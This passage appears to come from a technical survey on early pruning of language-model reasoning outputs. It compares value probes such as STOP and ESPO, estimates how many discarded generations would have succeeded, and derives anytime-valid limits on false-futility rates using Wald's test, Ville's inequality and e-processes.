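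Labelling a prefix by a single outcome looks crude, since a prefix with a value of 0.3 will get a label of 1 in some outputs and 0 in others. But the usual training loss handles this correctly. If the true value is *p* and the probe predicts *v*, the average loss is

−p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v),

which is smallest when *v* = *p*. A probe with enough data, and enough flexibility to represent the true value, would therefore learn it. The probe adds only about 10,000 parameters and runs at every token at negligible cost, though training took roughly 10 to 40 hours.

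Davidov and colleagues tested the continuous rule on two small models against several alternatives, including probes that read only the prompt or only a fixed position in the output. On the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, the continuous rule raised Phi-3's accuracy from 16% to 64% by discarding 90% of the outputs. At the same discard rate, the best method that read only the prompt reached 34%, and the best that checked at token 100 reached 33%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the continuous rule raised accuracy from 43% to 91%, compared with 69% for the best prompt-only method and 75% for the best token-100 method. The continuous rule stopped generations before the halfway point on average, and within the first 15% when it discarded 90% of the outputs.

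The advantage persisted under some less favorable conditions. A probe trained on grade-school problems worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on that benchmark. Adding random noise to the estimates reduced accuracy gradually, and more on the harder problems. If developers set the threshold to discard a fixed share of outputs, only the ranking of the estimates matters, so a probe whose estimates are all too high can still be used to select outputs well.

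However, these results pool outputs from different problems, so a probe can raise accuracy among the surviving outputs by recognising hard problems, even if it can't tell a good attempt at a problem from a bad one. The methods that read only the prompt can only recognise hard problems, and they doubled Phi-3's accuracy. Some of the remaining improvement must come from the output, but the output also reveals more about how hard the problem is. In GRPO, every rollout in a group answers the same prompt, so only differences between attempts are useful there.

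Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined more closely what a probe learns from final answers. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random correct output higher than a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On finished outputs from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.81. A classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was statistically reliable, but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for attributing the lead to the hidden states.

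They also sampled continuations from points along each incorrect output. Some outputs were near misses, from which more than 10% of continuations still succeeded at the last point measured. Others had become unrecoverable partway through, so their true value at the end was lower. Yet for the larger model, the probe scored a randomly chosen unrecoverable output above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the difference in labels may not fully explain the gap. A developer who relied on the first probe late in a generation would still tend to continue unrecoverable outputs in preference to near misses.

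### Labels from sampled continuations

Bi and colleagues train their method, STOP, on labels of the second kind. They began with about 1,000 AIME problems from 1984 to 2023 and a set of graduate-level science questions. The language model made 32 full attempts at each problem. The researchers dropped problems with more than 28 or fewer than 4 correct attempts, and cut the attempts at the remaining problems to their first 2,048 tokens. They then sampled 32 continuations from each of these prefixes and used the fraction that reached the right answer as the prefix's label.

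Labelling prefixes takes a lot of computation. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, labelling 23,264 prefixes meant generating about 744,000 continuations and took 43 hours on eight H100 GPUs. For a 20-billion-parameter model, labelling 10,250 prefixes took 76 hours. Each model needs its own labels, because the same prefix can have a different value for a different model.

Individual labels are still noisy. If a prefix's true value is 0.05, there is a 19% chance that all 32 continuations fail and its label is 0. These errors largely average out over many prefixes. The same is true of final-answer labels, which are in effect continuation-sampled labels with one continuation. Both kinds of label are right on average, and the extra continuations only reduce the noise.

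Bi and colleagues used AIME 2024 to compare labelling each prefix with one continuation and with 32. Of the outputs that STOP kept, 35.4% were correct with one continuation and 36.7% with 32. STOP keeps 8 outputs for each of the 30 problems, so the difference is 3 outputs in 240. Majority voting improved more, from 14 problems solved to 16. These gains are small for 32 times as many continuations, and the comparison doesn't show whether labelling 32 times as many prefixes once each would have worked better.

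STOP never trains on problems that the model solves less than an eighth of the time, which may be a more serious weakness. Under the limit derived from clinical trials, a rule with a low threshold can lose a larger share of successes on these problems than on easier ones.

### STOP and its competitors

STOP adds a few special tokens to the end of a stored prefix. A small set of extra weights, active only on those tokens, processes them together with the model's stored activations, and a classifier turns the result into a score. The original weights don't change, so the check doesn't affect how the surviving outputs continue.

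In the main experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished only the 8 of 64 prefixes that STOP ranked highest, and token use on AIME 2024 fell by about 74%, to 204,300 tokens per problem. This saving is little evidence of how well STOP ranks prefixes, because finishing any 8 of the 64 would save a similar amount. A method that ranked outputs by their similarity to one another saved 72%. The methods differ in the accuracy of the outputs they keep.

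Bi and colleagues ran the same test with one signal of each kind. The table gives average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 and for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, a harder mathematics competition. Choosing 8 outputs at random would match the first row on average.

| Signal | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 20B model, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 30.1% | 48.1% |
| Similarity to other outputs | 26.3% | 45.8% |
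| Published process reward model | 32.5% | 45.4% |
| Same reward model, retrained on STOP's labels | 37.5% | 48.8% |
| Token confidence | 32.9% | 46.3% |
| STOP | 37.9% | 52.9% |

The similarity method discards outputs that resemble others and was not designed to estimate success. If correct attempts resemble one another more than wrong ones do, it will discard correct ones first. Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its own text. It needs no training and no second model, but a wrong step can be written in very predictable words. Token confidence helped slightly in the first column and did worse than chance in the second.

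Bi and colleagues attribute STOP's lead to the internal activations, which carry information missing from the text. But the retrained reward model, which reads only text, closes nearly all of the gap to STOP in the first column, so most of STOP's advantage there came from its labels. In the second column, STOP keeps a lead of about 4 points. STOP is ahead in 15 of the 16 mathematics comparisons, so access to the activations does seem to help, but by less than the comparison with the published reward model suggests. The extra weights also helped. When the researchers removed them and trained only a linear classifier on the activations, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 36.7% to 31.7%.

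STOP was also the fastest of the three methods timed. It checked a batch of 16 prefixes in 0.20 seconds, compared with 1.13 for the process reward model, which has to read each prefix from the beginning. The similarity method's calculations took 0.38 seconds, but they interrupted generation so often that generation time rose from 33.2 to 40.6 seconds.

None of these accuracy figures counts the successes among the 56 prefixes that STOP discards.

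### How much text a prediction needs

Estimates generally improve as the output gets longer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) evaluates a score based on internal activations after 25%, 50% and 75% of the output. The score's performance improved consistently with more output, and at 75% it was usually close to its performance on the full text. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports that a two-layer probe could separate correct from incorrect reasoning in the early steps, and did so better as the reasoning went on.

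Cheshmi and colleagues give a formula for how prediction improves as more tokens are generated. If each token contributes independently to the score, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is √(τ/L). A correlation of 0.8 then requires 64% of the text. Their reward models came close to 0.8 after 32 tokens, but they were predicting the score at the end of the current step, which is much nearer than the end of the solution.

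In some models, activations from the first reasoning step already predict success well. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), they gave an AUROC of 0.787, or 98% of what the full output gave, though the first-step AUROC for a different model was only 0.686. The gap between the average scores of right and wrong outputs was largest at the first step in Qwen2.5-3B, but grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as reasoning continued in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper interprets the early signal as the model's awareness of its own errors. But much of the signal may simply reflect the difficulty of the problem, which doesn't depend on what the model has written. Davidov and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes predicted success with 60–76% accuracy before the model had produced any tokens.

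A developer can also act whenever the estimate becomes extreme, rather than at a fixed point. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, by stopping a run when the predicted chance of success rises above 90% or falls below 10%. On one benchmark, this ended 45% of runs early and saved 20% of the steps, and 84% of the predictions were right. On another, it ended 37% of runs early and saved 16% of the steps, and 90% of the predictions were right. With accurate estimates, at least 90% of the predictions should have been right on both benchmarks, so the predictor was overconfident on the first.

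Waiting for a better estimate uses many more tokens when there are many outputs. In STOP's main experiment, the 64 prefixes account for about 131,000 of the 204,300 tokens. Checking at 4,096 tokens instead would take up to 262,000 tokens before the rule had discarded anything. To make up for the extra tokens, the rule would have to discard a larger share of the outputs, which the better estimates may justify. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula for the best share to keep. In that formula, doubling the prefix length lowers the share by about a quarter for the same total budget. The formula also depends steeply on the typical answer length, but they fitted that part to only two sets of problems and one small model.

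## How often a discarded generation would have succeeded

Discarded generations have no answer to check, so finding out how many would have succeeded takes some of the computation that the stopping rule was meant to save.

### Two ways to count the losses

Developers can let a random sample of the generations marked for discarding run to the end. The fraction of the sample that succeeds estimates the pruned-success share. Combining this estimate with the successes among the surviving generations gives an estimate of the false-futility rate.

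In the earlier example, the rule discards 500 of 1,000 generations, and 15 of the 500 would have succeeded. Developers who finish 100 of the 500 can expect about 3 successes. The 95% interval for 3 in 100 runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so with 285 successes among the survivors, the false-futility rate could be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Finishing all 500 narrows the range for the false-futility rate to about 3% to 8%, but then the rule saves no computation. A rule that runs on many thousands of generations is easier to audit, because developers can finish a small random sample from each batch and eventually combine the samples into a precise estimate.

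The other method estimates each prefix's true value by sampling many continuations from the point where the rule stopped it. The two methods agree on average, but only the second provides much information about individual prefixes. A pruned-success share of 3% could come from 500 prefixes that each had a 3% chance of success, or from 485 that were certain to fail and 15 that were certain to succeed. No estimate could have identified the losses in advance in the first case, whereas a better estimate would have saved all 15 in the second.

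For *n* randomly chosen prefixes with *K* continuations each, the variance of the estimated share is

[ Var(V) + (mean of V(1 − V)) / K ] / n,

where *V* is the true value of a prefix. Extra continuations shrink only the second term, while extra prefixes shrink both. Developers who want only the error rate should therefore finish as many different generations as they can, once each. Those who want to know which prefixes the rule misjudges need many continuations from a smaller number.

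Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the first method during reinforcement learning in *ESPO*. Their rule stops a rollout when the model has recently been choosing tokens to which it gave a low probability and a second network, the critic, predicts a low reward. The rule adjusts itself to stop about 25% of rollouts. To count its errors, they let the rollouts it would have stopped finish, but excluded everything after the stopping point from the training update.

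The paper reports a false-positive rate of 2.7% but describes it in two incompatible ways. One description treats it as a share of all rollouts, which would mean that about 11% of the stopped rollouts were going to succeed. If 30% of all rollouts were going to succeed, the false-futility rate would then be 9%. The other description treats it as a share of the potentially correct rollouts, so the false-futility rate is 2.7%. Stopping the same number of rollouts at random would lose 25% of those that were going to succeed, which is well above either figure.

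### What average accuracy hides

Bi and colleagues don't count the successes that STOP discards, but we can estimate the number from their published accuracies. With the smallest model on AIME 2024, 30.10% of all outputs were correct, so about 19.3 of the 64 prefixes for an average problem would succeed. STOP kept 8 prefixes, and 37.92% of those led to correct answers, or about 3.0 per problem. The other 16.2 successes, or 84%, were among the 56 prefixes it discarded. Choosing 8 prefixes at random would lose 87.5% of the successes on average.

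The general formula is

false-futility rate = 1 − (share kept) × (accuracy of the kept outputs / accuracy of all outputs).

The table applies it to four of the published results. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | All 64 correct | Kept 8 correct | Discarded 56 that would be correct | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 37.9% | 29.0% | 84% |
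| 1.5B, GPQA Diamond | 33.1% | 48.4% | 30.9% | 82% |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 76.9% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 87% |
| 20B, HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 86% |

These are estimates, because each AIME or HMMT figure for the kept outputs is based on only 240 outputs, but the discarded prefixes were clearly almost as likely as the average prefix to lead to the right answer. In the third row, about three-quarters of the discarded paths, which Bi and colleagues call "futile", would have reached it.

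Most of this loss comes from the budget. Eight places can hold at most 8 of the 19.3 successes in the first row, so even a perfect ranking would lose at least 58%. Under a budget, a prefix is discarded because it ranks below the 8 that are kept, and most of the 56 discarded prefixes might still have succeeded. A threshold rule instead stops a generation because its predicted chance of success is low.

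Discarding some generations that would have succeeded need not make a vote less accurate, because its accuracy depends more on the share of right answers than on their number. Bi and colleagues report that STOP raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90% under a fixed compute budget.

Someone collecting correct outputs as training data needs to know how many each method produces. In the first row of the table, generating all 64 outputs took 782,300 tokens, or about 41,000 for each correct one. STOP used 204,300 tokens, or about 67,000 for each correct one. Without pruning, the same 204,300 tokens would produce about 17 complete outputs, 5 of them correct, compared with 3 correct outputs from STOP. Pruning does worse here because the 64 prefixes take up about 131,000 tokens before any output is finished. STOP would break even if 63% of the outputs it kept were correct.

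In the other three rows, STOP also uses more compute per correct output. Bi and colleagues suggest using STOP in reinforcement learning to get more high-quality training signal from the same compute. At these settings, it would produce fewer correct outputs from that compute, though keeping a larger share of the prefixes might change that.

Training can also suffer because the update counts a stopped rollout as a failure. ESPO gives every stopped rollout a reward of −1, including any that would have succeeded. When Li and colleagues stopped the same share of rollouts at random, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.3% without stopping and 46.3% with ESPO's rule. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested one way this can happen, using only rollouts that had ended in success. More aggressive false stopping lowered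 the average advantage of the first 500 tokens, so the model would get less credit for early exploration that had led to success.

### Whether a bad start can recover

Arguments for early pruning often assume that an early mistake is final. Bi and colleagues write that early errors often lead to "irreversible failure". Li and colleagues, who introduced ESPO, go further and state that a rollout cannot recover after a wrong step.

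There is some evidence for the weaker claim that a bad start lowers the chance of success. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), by several of the researchers behind STOP, short flawed beginnings lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on selected AIME problems by 19.9 points. The drop was only 7.8 points when parallel attempts could share their progress. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes cases in which a model made an early wrong commitment and then tended to rationalise it instead of revising it. These results are far from showing that a bad start leaves no chance of success.

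Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured how often a model still reaches the right answer when it continues from part of a wrong one. They compared five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 131 MATH-500 questions that every version had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. For each version and question, they took one wrong answer and one right answer, cut each at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. The table shows the success rates of three versions at the 30% cut.

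| Version of the model | From the question alone | After 30% of a wrong answer | After 30% of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on failure prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

When the original model continued from nearly the first third of an answer that had ended wrong, it still succeeded 38% of the time, about three-quarters as often as from a fresh start. A rule that discarded every such prefix would therefore throw away many generations that would have succeeded. A pruning rule would discard only the prefixes with the lowest estimates, however, so 38% isn't the error rate of any such rule. The selection of questions also leaves out problems that the model never solves.

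The gap between the last two columns shows how much the first 30% settles. If it settled everything, continuations of wrong answers would always fail and continuations of right answers would always succeed, a gap of 100 points. If it settled nothing, the gap would be zero. For a single question with success rate *p*, the expected gap at a fixed point equals

Var(V) / (p(1 − p)),

which is the share of the variance in the outcome that the prefix explains. For the original model the gap is 32 points, so even a perfect value estimate would leave about two-thirds of the variance unexplained. This is approximate, because Kim and colleagues cut at a percentage of the final length, which nobody knows while an output is still running.

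Recovery also depends on training. For the last version in the table, Kim and colleagues took problems that the model almost always solved, found rare wrong answers, and cut each one off where about half of new continuations would succeed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning starting from those prefixes. This model lost 6.5 points when continuing from the first 30% of a wrong answer, compared with 12.0 for the original and 16.9 for the version trained on medium-difficulty problems, even though the two trained versions had nearly the same average accuracy on standard tests. It also benefited less from a good start. A value estimate fitted to the original model would probably be too low for this one after a bad start.

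The average success rate can decline gradually even when the rate for individual outputs drops sharply. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cuts failed outputs from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 at ten points and samples 16 continuations from each point. In the examples it plots, the success rate is high at early cuts, then falls sharply and stays low. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies the same method to 47 failed runs by coding agents, on tasks the agent otherwise solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and it was never only the last step. Stopping after such a step loses few potential successes, but the developer has to recognise the step without sampling dozens of continuations.

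Low values don't always stay low. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that the measured values along failed outputs were mostly low but rose and fell erratically. Across outputs, most changes were small, but a few greatly raised the chance of success. A rule that stops as soon as the value falls below a threshold misses these rare jumps. Davidov and colleagues call this loss the expected recovery surplus.

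A model can have a wrong answer midway through a generation and still correct it by the end. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) studies early stopping, which takes the model's current answer instead of discarding the output, and compares wrong early answers with what the same runs produced when left to finish. When the stopping signal was the model's confidence, 42.4% of the wrong answers would have been right by the end, compared with 54.8% when the signal was an answer that had stayed the same.

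Zhu and colleagues found successful continuations for some failed outputs, but these are weaker evidence of recovery because they started before the mistake. They show that the model could have avoided the mistake, but not whether it could have recovered after making it.

Chance still affects the outcome near the end of the reasoning. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* found lucky guesses among short, correct rollouts on hard problems. New continuations from 90% of the way through the reasoning in these rollouts were correct as little as 74% of the time on average. Short wrong rollouts also predicted the outcomes of their continuations less reliably than long wrong ones did.

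The count of lost successes is an imperfect measure of what training loses, because a discarded generation that would have ended correctly may have been a lucky guess, which is no great loss, and one that would have ended wrong may have contained good reasoning. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* therefore cuts each rollout partway, replaces its reward with the average reward of 8 continuations from the cut, and swaps some wrong rollouts on promising paths for correct continuations. One model trained this way reached 95.4% accuracy on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% under ordinary GRPO. With only 2 continuations, it reached 94.6%. But the cut has to come late. When it came in the first quarter of the reasoning, training made the model worse, because the average then mostly reflected the difficulty of the problem.

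Models also abandon their own reasoning when it could still succeed. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3-8B's reasoning on logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles into trees and computed whether each branch could still lead to a solution. In 30% of outputs, the model rejected at least one viable branch for a false reason. It never returned to the rejected branch in 79% of cases on the logic puzzles, 82% on the arithmetic puzzles and 98.5% on the planning puzzles. Yet outputs with such a rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length on the same task. The rejections mainly wasted tokens, with a median of 37.5% of the output generated away from the rejected branch.

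Rejecting a branch is only analogous to pruning a generation, because a model that rejects a good branch can still find another route, while a discarded generation cannot continue. If the final answer is chosen by vote, though, other rollouts on the same prompt can supply the missing answer. ARBOR also counts a branch as viable if any solution remains, however unlikely the model is to find it, so its percentages are not false-futility rates.

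### Tokens saved against successes lost

A graph can show the trade-off, with the share of tokens saved on the horizontal axis and the share of successes lost on the vertical axis. Without pruning, both shares are zero. Cancelling generations at random before they start gives points on the diagonal, so saving 30% of the tokens loses 30% of the successes. Each threshold of a pruning rule gives one point, and a useful rule's points lie below the diagonal.

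With accurate estimates and a single check, the curve starts nearly flat and steepens as the threshold rises. If the overall success rate is *s*, raising the threshold from *c* to discard another 1% of the generations loses a further *c*/*s* percent of the successes. At a threshold of 0.05, that is 0.17% if the success rate is 30%, and 1% if it is 5%, which is no better than discarding generations at random. STOP's main test is far up the steep part of the curve because it discards 87.5% of the prefixes whatever their values.

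*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) measures points on such a curve for coding agents. The developer sets the largest share of would-be successes that its rule may lose. With that limit at 25%, the rule caught 68.3% of the failing runs and saved 49.0% of the tokens, while competing methods saved about 33% to 37%. That is well below the diagonal, but a quarter of the successes is a lot to lose unless restarts can recover many of them.

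*Structural Grid Descriptors Predict Within-Task Solver Success on ARC-AGI* (2026) reports a much better result, though for a search program that solves grid puzzles rather than a language model. At the middle threshold, the rule stopped 5,057 of 11,200 runs, including 13 of the 270 that would have succeeded. Stopping the same number at random would have lost about 122 successes. The false-futility rate, the share of would-be successes that were stopped, was 4.8%, while only 0.26% of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

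The tradeoff between tokens saved and successes lost follows a different curve for each checking time. If the check comes after a fraction *f* of a typical output, discarding a share *d* of the generations saves roughly *d*(1 − *f*) of the tokens. Discarding half of them saves 40% if the check comes a fifth of the way through, but only 20% if it comes three-fifths of the way through, though the later check may lose fewer successes. The saving is larger when the discarded outputs would have been unusually long.

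Bi and colleagues varied the prefix length and the share of outputs kept on AIME 2024. With 2,048-token prefixes, the best share to keep fell from about a half to about a quarter as the compute budget grew. With 4,096-token prefixes, it was between a sixth and an eighth. They conclude that longer prefixes allow heavier pruning "without sacrificing correct solutions". But they measured the accuracy of the final answer, and if 30% of outputs would succeed, keeping only an eighth of all outputs must discard more than half of the correct ones.

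*Doomed from the Start* (2026) places a check in each of the first six rounds of an agent's run. Each check can discard runs that would have succeeded, and these losses add up, so the paper measures the share of would-be successes that survive all six checks, which is one minus the false-futility rate.

A developer can draw the whole curve for repeated checks from one set of completed generations. Any threshold above a successful generation's lowest value estimate would have discarded that generation. *StopLoss* (2026) chooses its threshold using the equivalent figure, the highest predicted chance of failure in each successful run. The tokens saved are those a generation produced after the first check at which its estimate fell below the threshold.

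Even a rule well below the diagonal may use compute poorly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares a policy that only stops unpromising runs with one that allocates more attempts to selected tasks. Across several token budgets, the stopping policy solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than the allocation policy and did no better than attempting the tasks in rotation. Adding the failure predictor to the allocation policy made no reliable difference.

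## Error guarantees that hold however often the output is checked

A probe can update its value estimate at every token, which gives a pruning rule thousands of chances to stop a good generation by mistake. Stochastic curtailment, the clinical-trial rule that stops when conditional power is low, has an error limit that holds for any number of checks. A more general theory, based on betting, explains why such limits exist and gives a separate limit for each prompt. The theory depends on stating exactly which hypothesis a rule tests, and several published stopping methods test a hypothesis other than that the output will succeed.

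### Wald's test and fair bets

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which chooses between two fixed hypotheses by examining data one observation at a time. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the data so far under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first. Let α be the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing the second hypothesis, and β the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing the first. The tester chooses the second once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, chooses the first once it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise takes another observation.

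Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio of biased to fair by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. With both error rates set at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Eight heads in a row are enough to call the coin biased, and five tails in a row to call it fair.

The same numbers apply to a gambler who starts with $1 and always stakes half her money on heads at even odds. A head multiplies her money by 1.5 and a tail by 0.5. If the coin is fair, her expected wealth after the next toss equals her present wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a *martingale*. If the coin favours tails, her wealth falls on average. A process whose expected next value is never more than its present value is a *supermartingale*.

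*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the chance that it ever reaches *b* is at most 1/*b*. For example, suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with $1, play a fair game, and go home as soon as they have $20. On average they still hold no more than $1,000 between them, so on average no more than 50 of them can have gone home with $20, however long they play. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) compares this with Markov's inequality, by which a single fair bet doubles a gambler's money at most half the time. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever doubling it over an endless series of fair bets is also at most half.

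Someone who calls the coin biased as soon as the gambler has $20 will therefore be wrong about a fair coin at most 5% of the time, even if they check after every toss and never stop tossing. Statisticians call this guarantee *anytime-valid*, and ordinary significance tests don't provide it.

Many hypotheses cover more than one possibility. Statisticians test these with an *e-process*, a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every possibility the hypothesis allows. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin has one of two known biases. Two gamblers start with $1 each, and the first bets at odds that are fair under one bias while the second bets at odds that are fair under the other. The smaller of their two fortunes is an e-process. Whichever of the two biases the coin has, one gambler is playing a fair game, and the smaller fortune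 never exceeds that gambler's, so Ville's inequality still applies.

A valid test can be useless if it never raises an alarm. A gambler who never bets keeps her $1 forever, so she never raises a false alarm, but she never detects a real effect either. For this reason, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) treat validity and efficiency as separate properties in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. They show that a likelihood ratio like Wald's takes about (log *b*)/μ observations to reach *b*, where μ is its average logarithmic growth per observation when the alternative is true. For the coin that lands heads 75% of the time, μ is 0.13, so the gambler needs about 23 tosses on average to reach $20.

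### A limit on false futility

The hypothesis is now that a generation will succeed, and the gambler bets against it. Her wealth is V₀/Vₜ, the prompt's starting success rate divided by the true value of the current prefix, so she gains when that value falls.

The bet is fair or worse for her, as the earlier example of 1,000 generations shows. Let all of them answer the same prompt, with V₀ = 0.3. Suppose that at the first check half have a value of 0.03 and half a value of 0.57, so that 15 of the first 500 will succeed and 285 of the second. Among the 300 successes, V₀/Vₜ is 0.3/0.03 = 10 in 15 cases and 0.3/0.57 = 0.526 in 285. The average is

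(15 × 10 + 285 × 0.526) / 300 = 1,

which is where the gambler started.

The general proof follows one token at a time. Let the model choose token *w* with probability *p*(*w*), and let *V*(*w*) be the value afterwards. Successful generations contain promising tokens more often than the model's probabilities would suggest. Among them, the next token is *w* with probability *p*(*w*)*V*(*w*)/Vₜ. The expected new wealth is therefore

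Σ [p(w)V(w)/Vₜ] × [V₀/V(w)] = (V₀/Vₜ) × Σ p(w),

where both sums run over tokens that leave some chance of success. The last sum is at most 1, so the gambler's wealth can't grow on average. It is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and Ville's inequality gives

P(Vₜ ever falls to a·V₀ or lower, given success) ≤ a.

A developer who stops a generation when its true value falls to a tenth of the starting value loses at most 10% of the successes, even when checking at every token. Mistakes can't add up across checks as they can with a learned estimate, because when the true value falls that far, most generations with that prefix fail.

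The identity that connects the false-futility rate with the pruned-success share gives a tighter limit more simply. If the pruned generations would succeed with probability at most *c*, then

false-futility rate ≤ c × (share pruned) / V₀.

In the running example this is 0.03 × 0.5/0.3 = 5%, exactly the share of successes that the rule loses. Ville's inequality gives a looser bound of 0.03/0.3 = 10%, because it does not use the fact that half the generations survive.

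de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, derive a formula for this slack. For any boundary *b* they split the gambler's initial $1 into four parts:

1 = b × P(reaching b) + overshoot + average losses + money left below b.

In the running example, with *b* = 10, the four parts are 0.5, 0, 0.215 and 0.285. These match the outcomes of the 1,000 generations. The rule discards 500, none with a value below the threshold, while 215 finish and fail, and 285 finish and succeed. The loss would reach the full 10% only if the rule discarded every generation at exactly the threshold. That can't happen, because the average value would then drop from 0.3 to 0.03, and the average of true values never changes.

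They also show how to tighten the inequality when the gambler's wealth has a floor. A value can't exceed 1, so V₀/Vₜ can't fall below V₀. The limit then improves from *a* to

a(1 − V₀) / (1 − a·V₀),

or 7.2% in the example. With *c* written for *a*·V₀, this is the same limit that stochastic curtailment gave for model outputs.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The limit depends on how the threshold compares with the prompt's starting value, V₀. A fixed threshold of 0.03 is a tenth of V₀ on a prompt with V₀ = 0.3, but on a prompt with V₀ = 0.02 every attempt starts below the threshold, so the rule discards them all. A relative threshold is set at a fraction of V₀, so it is lower for prompts with lower success rates.

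| V₀ | Most successes lost at a fixed threshold of 0.03 | Relative threshold with a = 0.1 | Most successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.03 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.002 | 10% |

These limits come from Ville's inequality, and actual losses will usually be smaller, except when the fixed threshold discards everything.

An average over prompts can hide that case. Suppose 500 generations answer an easy prompt with a success rate of 58% and 500 answer a hard one with a success rate of 2%. Together they would produce 290 + 10 = 300 correct answers. If the fixed rule discards all of the hard prompt's generations and none of the easy prompt's, its false-futility rate is 10/300, or 3.3%, but it loses every correct answer to the hard prompt.

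*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example of an accurate score failing to control this error. The score is 0.005 for 99% of outputs and 0.5 for the other 1%, and both values are the true probabilities of success. A developer who wants to lose at most 1% of successes might reject any output that scores below 0.01. That rule loses about half of them, because the overall success rate is only 0.995% and the low-scoring outputs are numerous enough to produce about half of all successes.

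Relative thresholds are harder to apply than fixed ones. On the hard prompt in the table, the developer has to distinguish a value of 0.02 from one of 0.002, and 1,000 continuations from a prefix with a value of 0.002 would contain only about 2 successes. The developer also has to know V₀. If the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, 50 earlier attempts have a 36% chance of containing no successes. A developer who then set V₀ to zero would never prune, which would preserve the guarantee but save no computation.

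On easy prompts, a relative threshold is more aggressive than the fixed one. It discards a prefix with a value of 0.08 if the prompt's usual success rate is 90%, but keeps one with a value of 0.01 if the usual rate is 2%. Someone who only wants the most correct answers from a given amount of computation would keep the first and discard the second. The relative rule suits a developer who needs some successes from every prompt, as in training.

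### When the estimate is wrong

Everything so far assumes the true value. If a developer prunes on an estimate, and the true value can be up to *k* times the estimate, then pruned generations succeed with probability at most *kc*. The limit becomes

false-futility rate ≤ k × c × (share pruned) / V₀.

In the running example, it rises from 5% to 10% if *k* is 2, and to 25% if *k* is 5. Only underestimates cause this increase. Overestimates make the rule keep more failures, which uses more computation but loses no successes.

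With a relative threshold, errors in the estimate of the starting value V₀ also matter, but in the opposite direction. If that estimate is twice the true value, the threshold is twice as high as it should be and the limit doubles again. An error that multiplies both estimates by the same factor cancels, because the rule depends only on their ratio.

The false-futility rate depends only on the *average* success rate of the generations that the rule discards, so the estimate doesn't have to be accurate for each prefix. If the estimates for discarded generations average 3% and about 3% of those generations would have succeeded, the limit holds. Statisticians would call such an estimate calibrated at the stopping time.

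Developers usually check calibration at fixed points, for example by collecting all 2,048-token prefixes with an estimate near 3% and counting how many succeed. That isn't enough for a rule that checks repeatedly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 generations would succeed if completed, and at each check a probe flags 15 of those 300 and 485 of the other 700, giving each flagged generation a 3% chance of success. The probe is calibrated at every check, since 15 of the 500 it flags would succeed. But if its mistakes at different checks are independent, after ten checks it has flagged about 120 of the 300 successes at least once, along with practically all of the failures. A rule that prunes at the first flag therefore has a false-futility rate of 40%, and about 15% of the 820 or so generations it discards would have succeeded.

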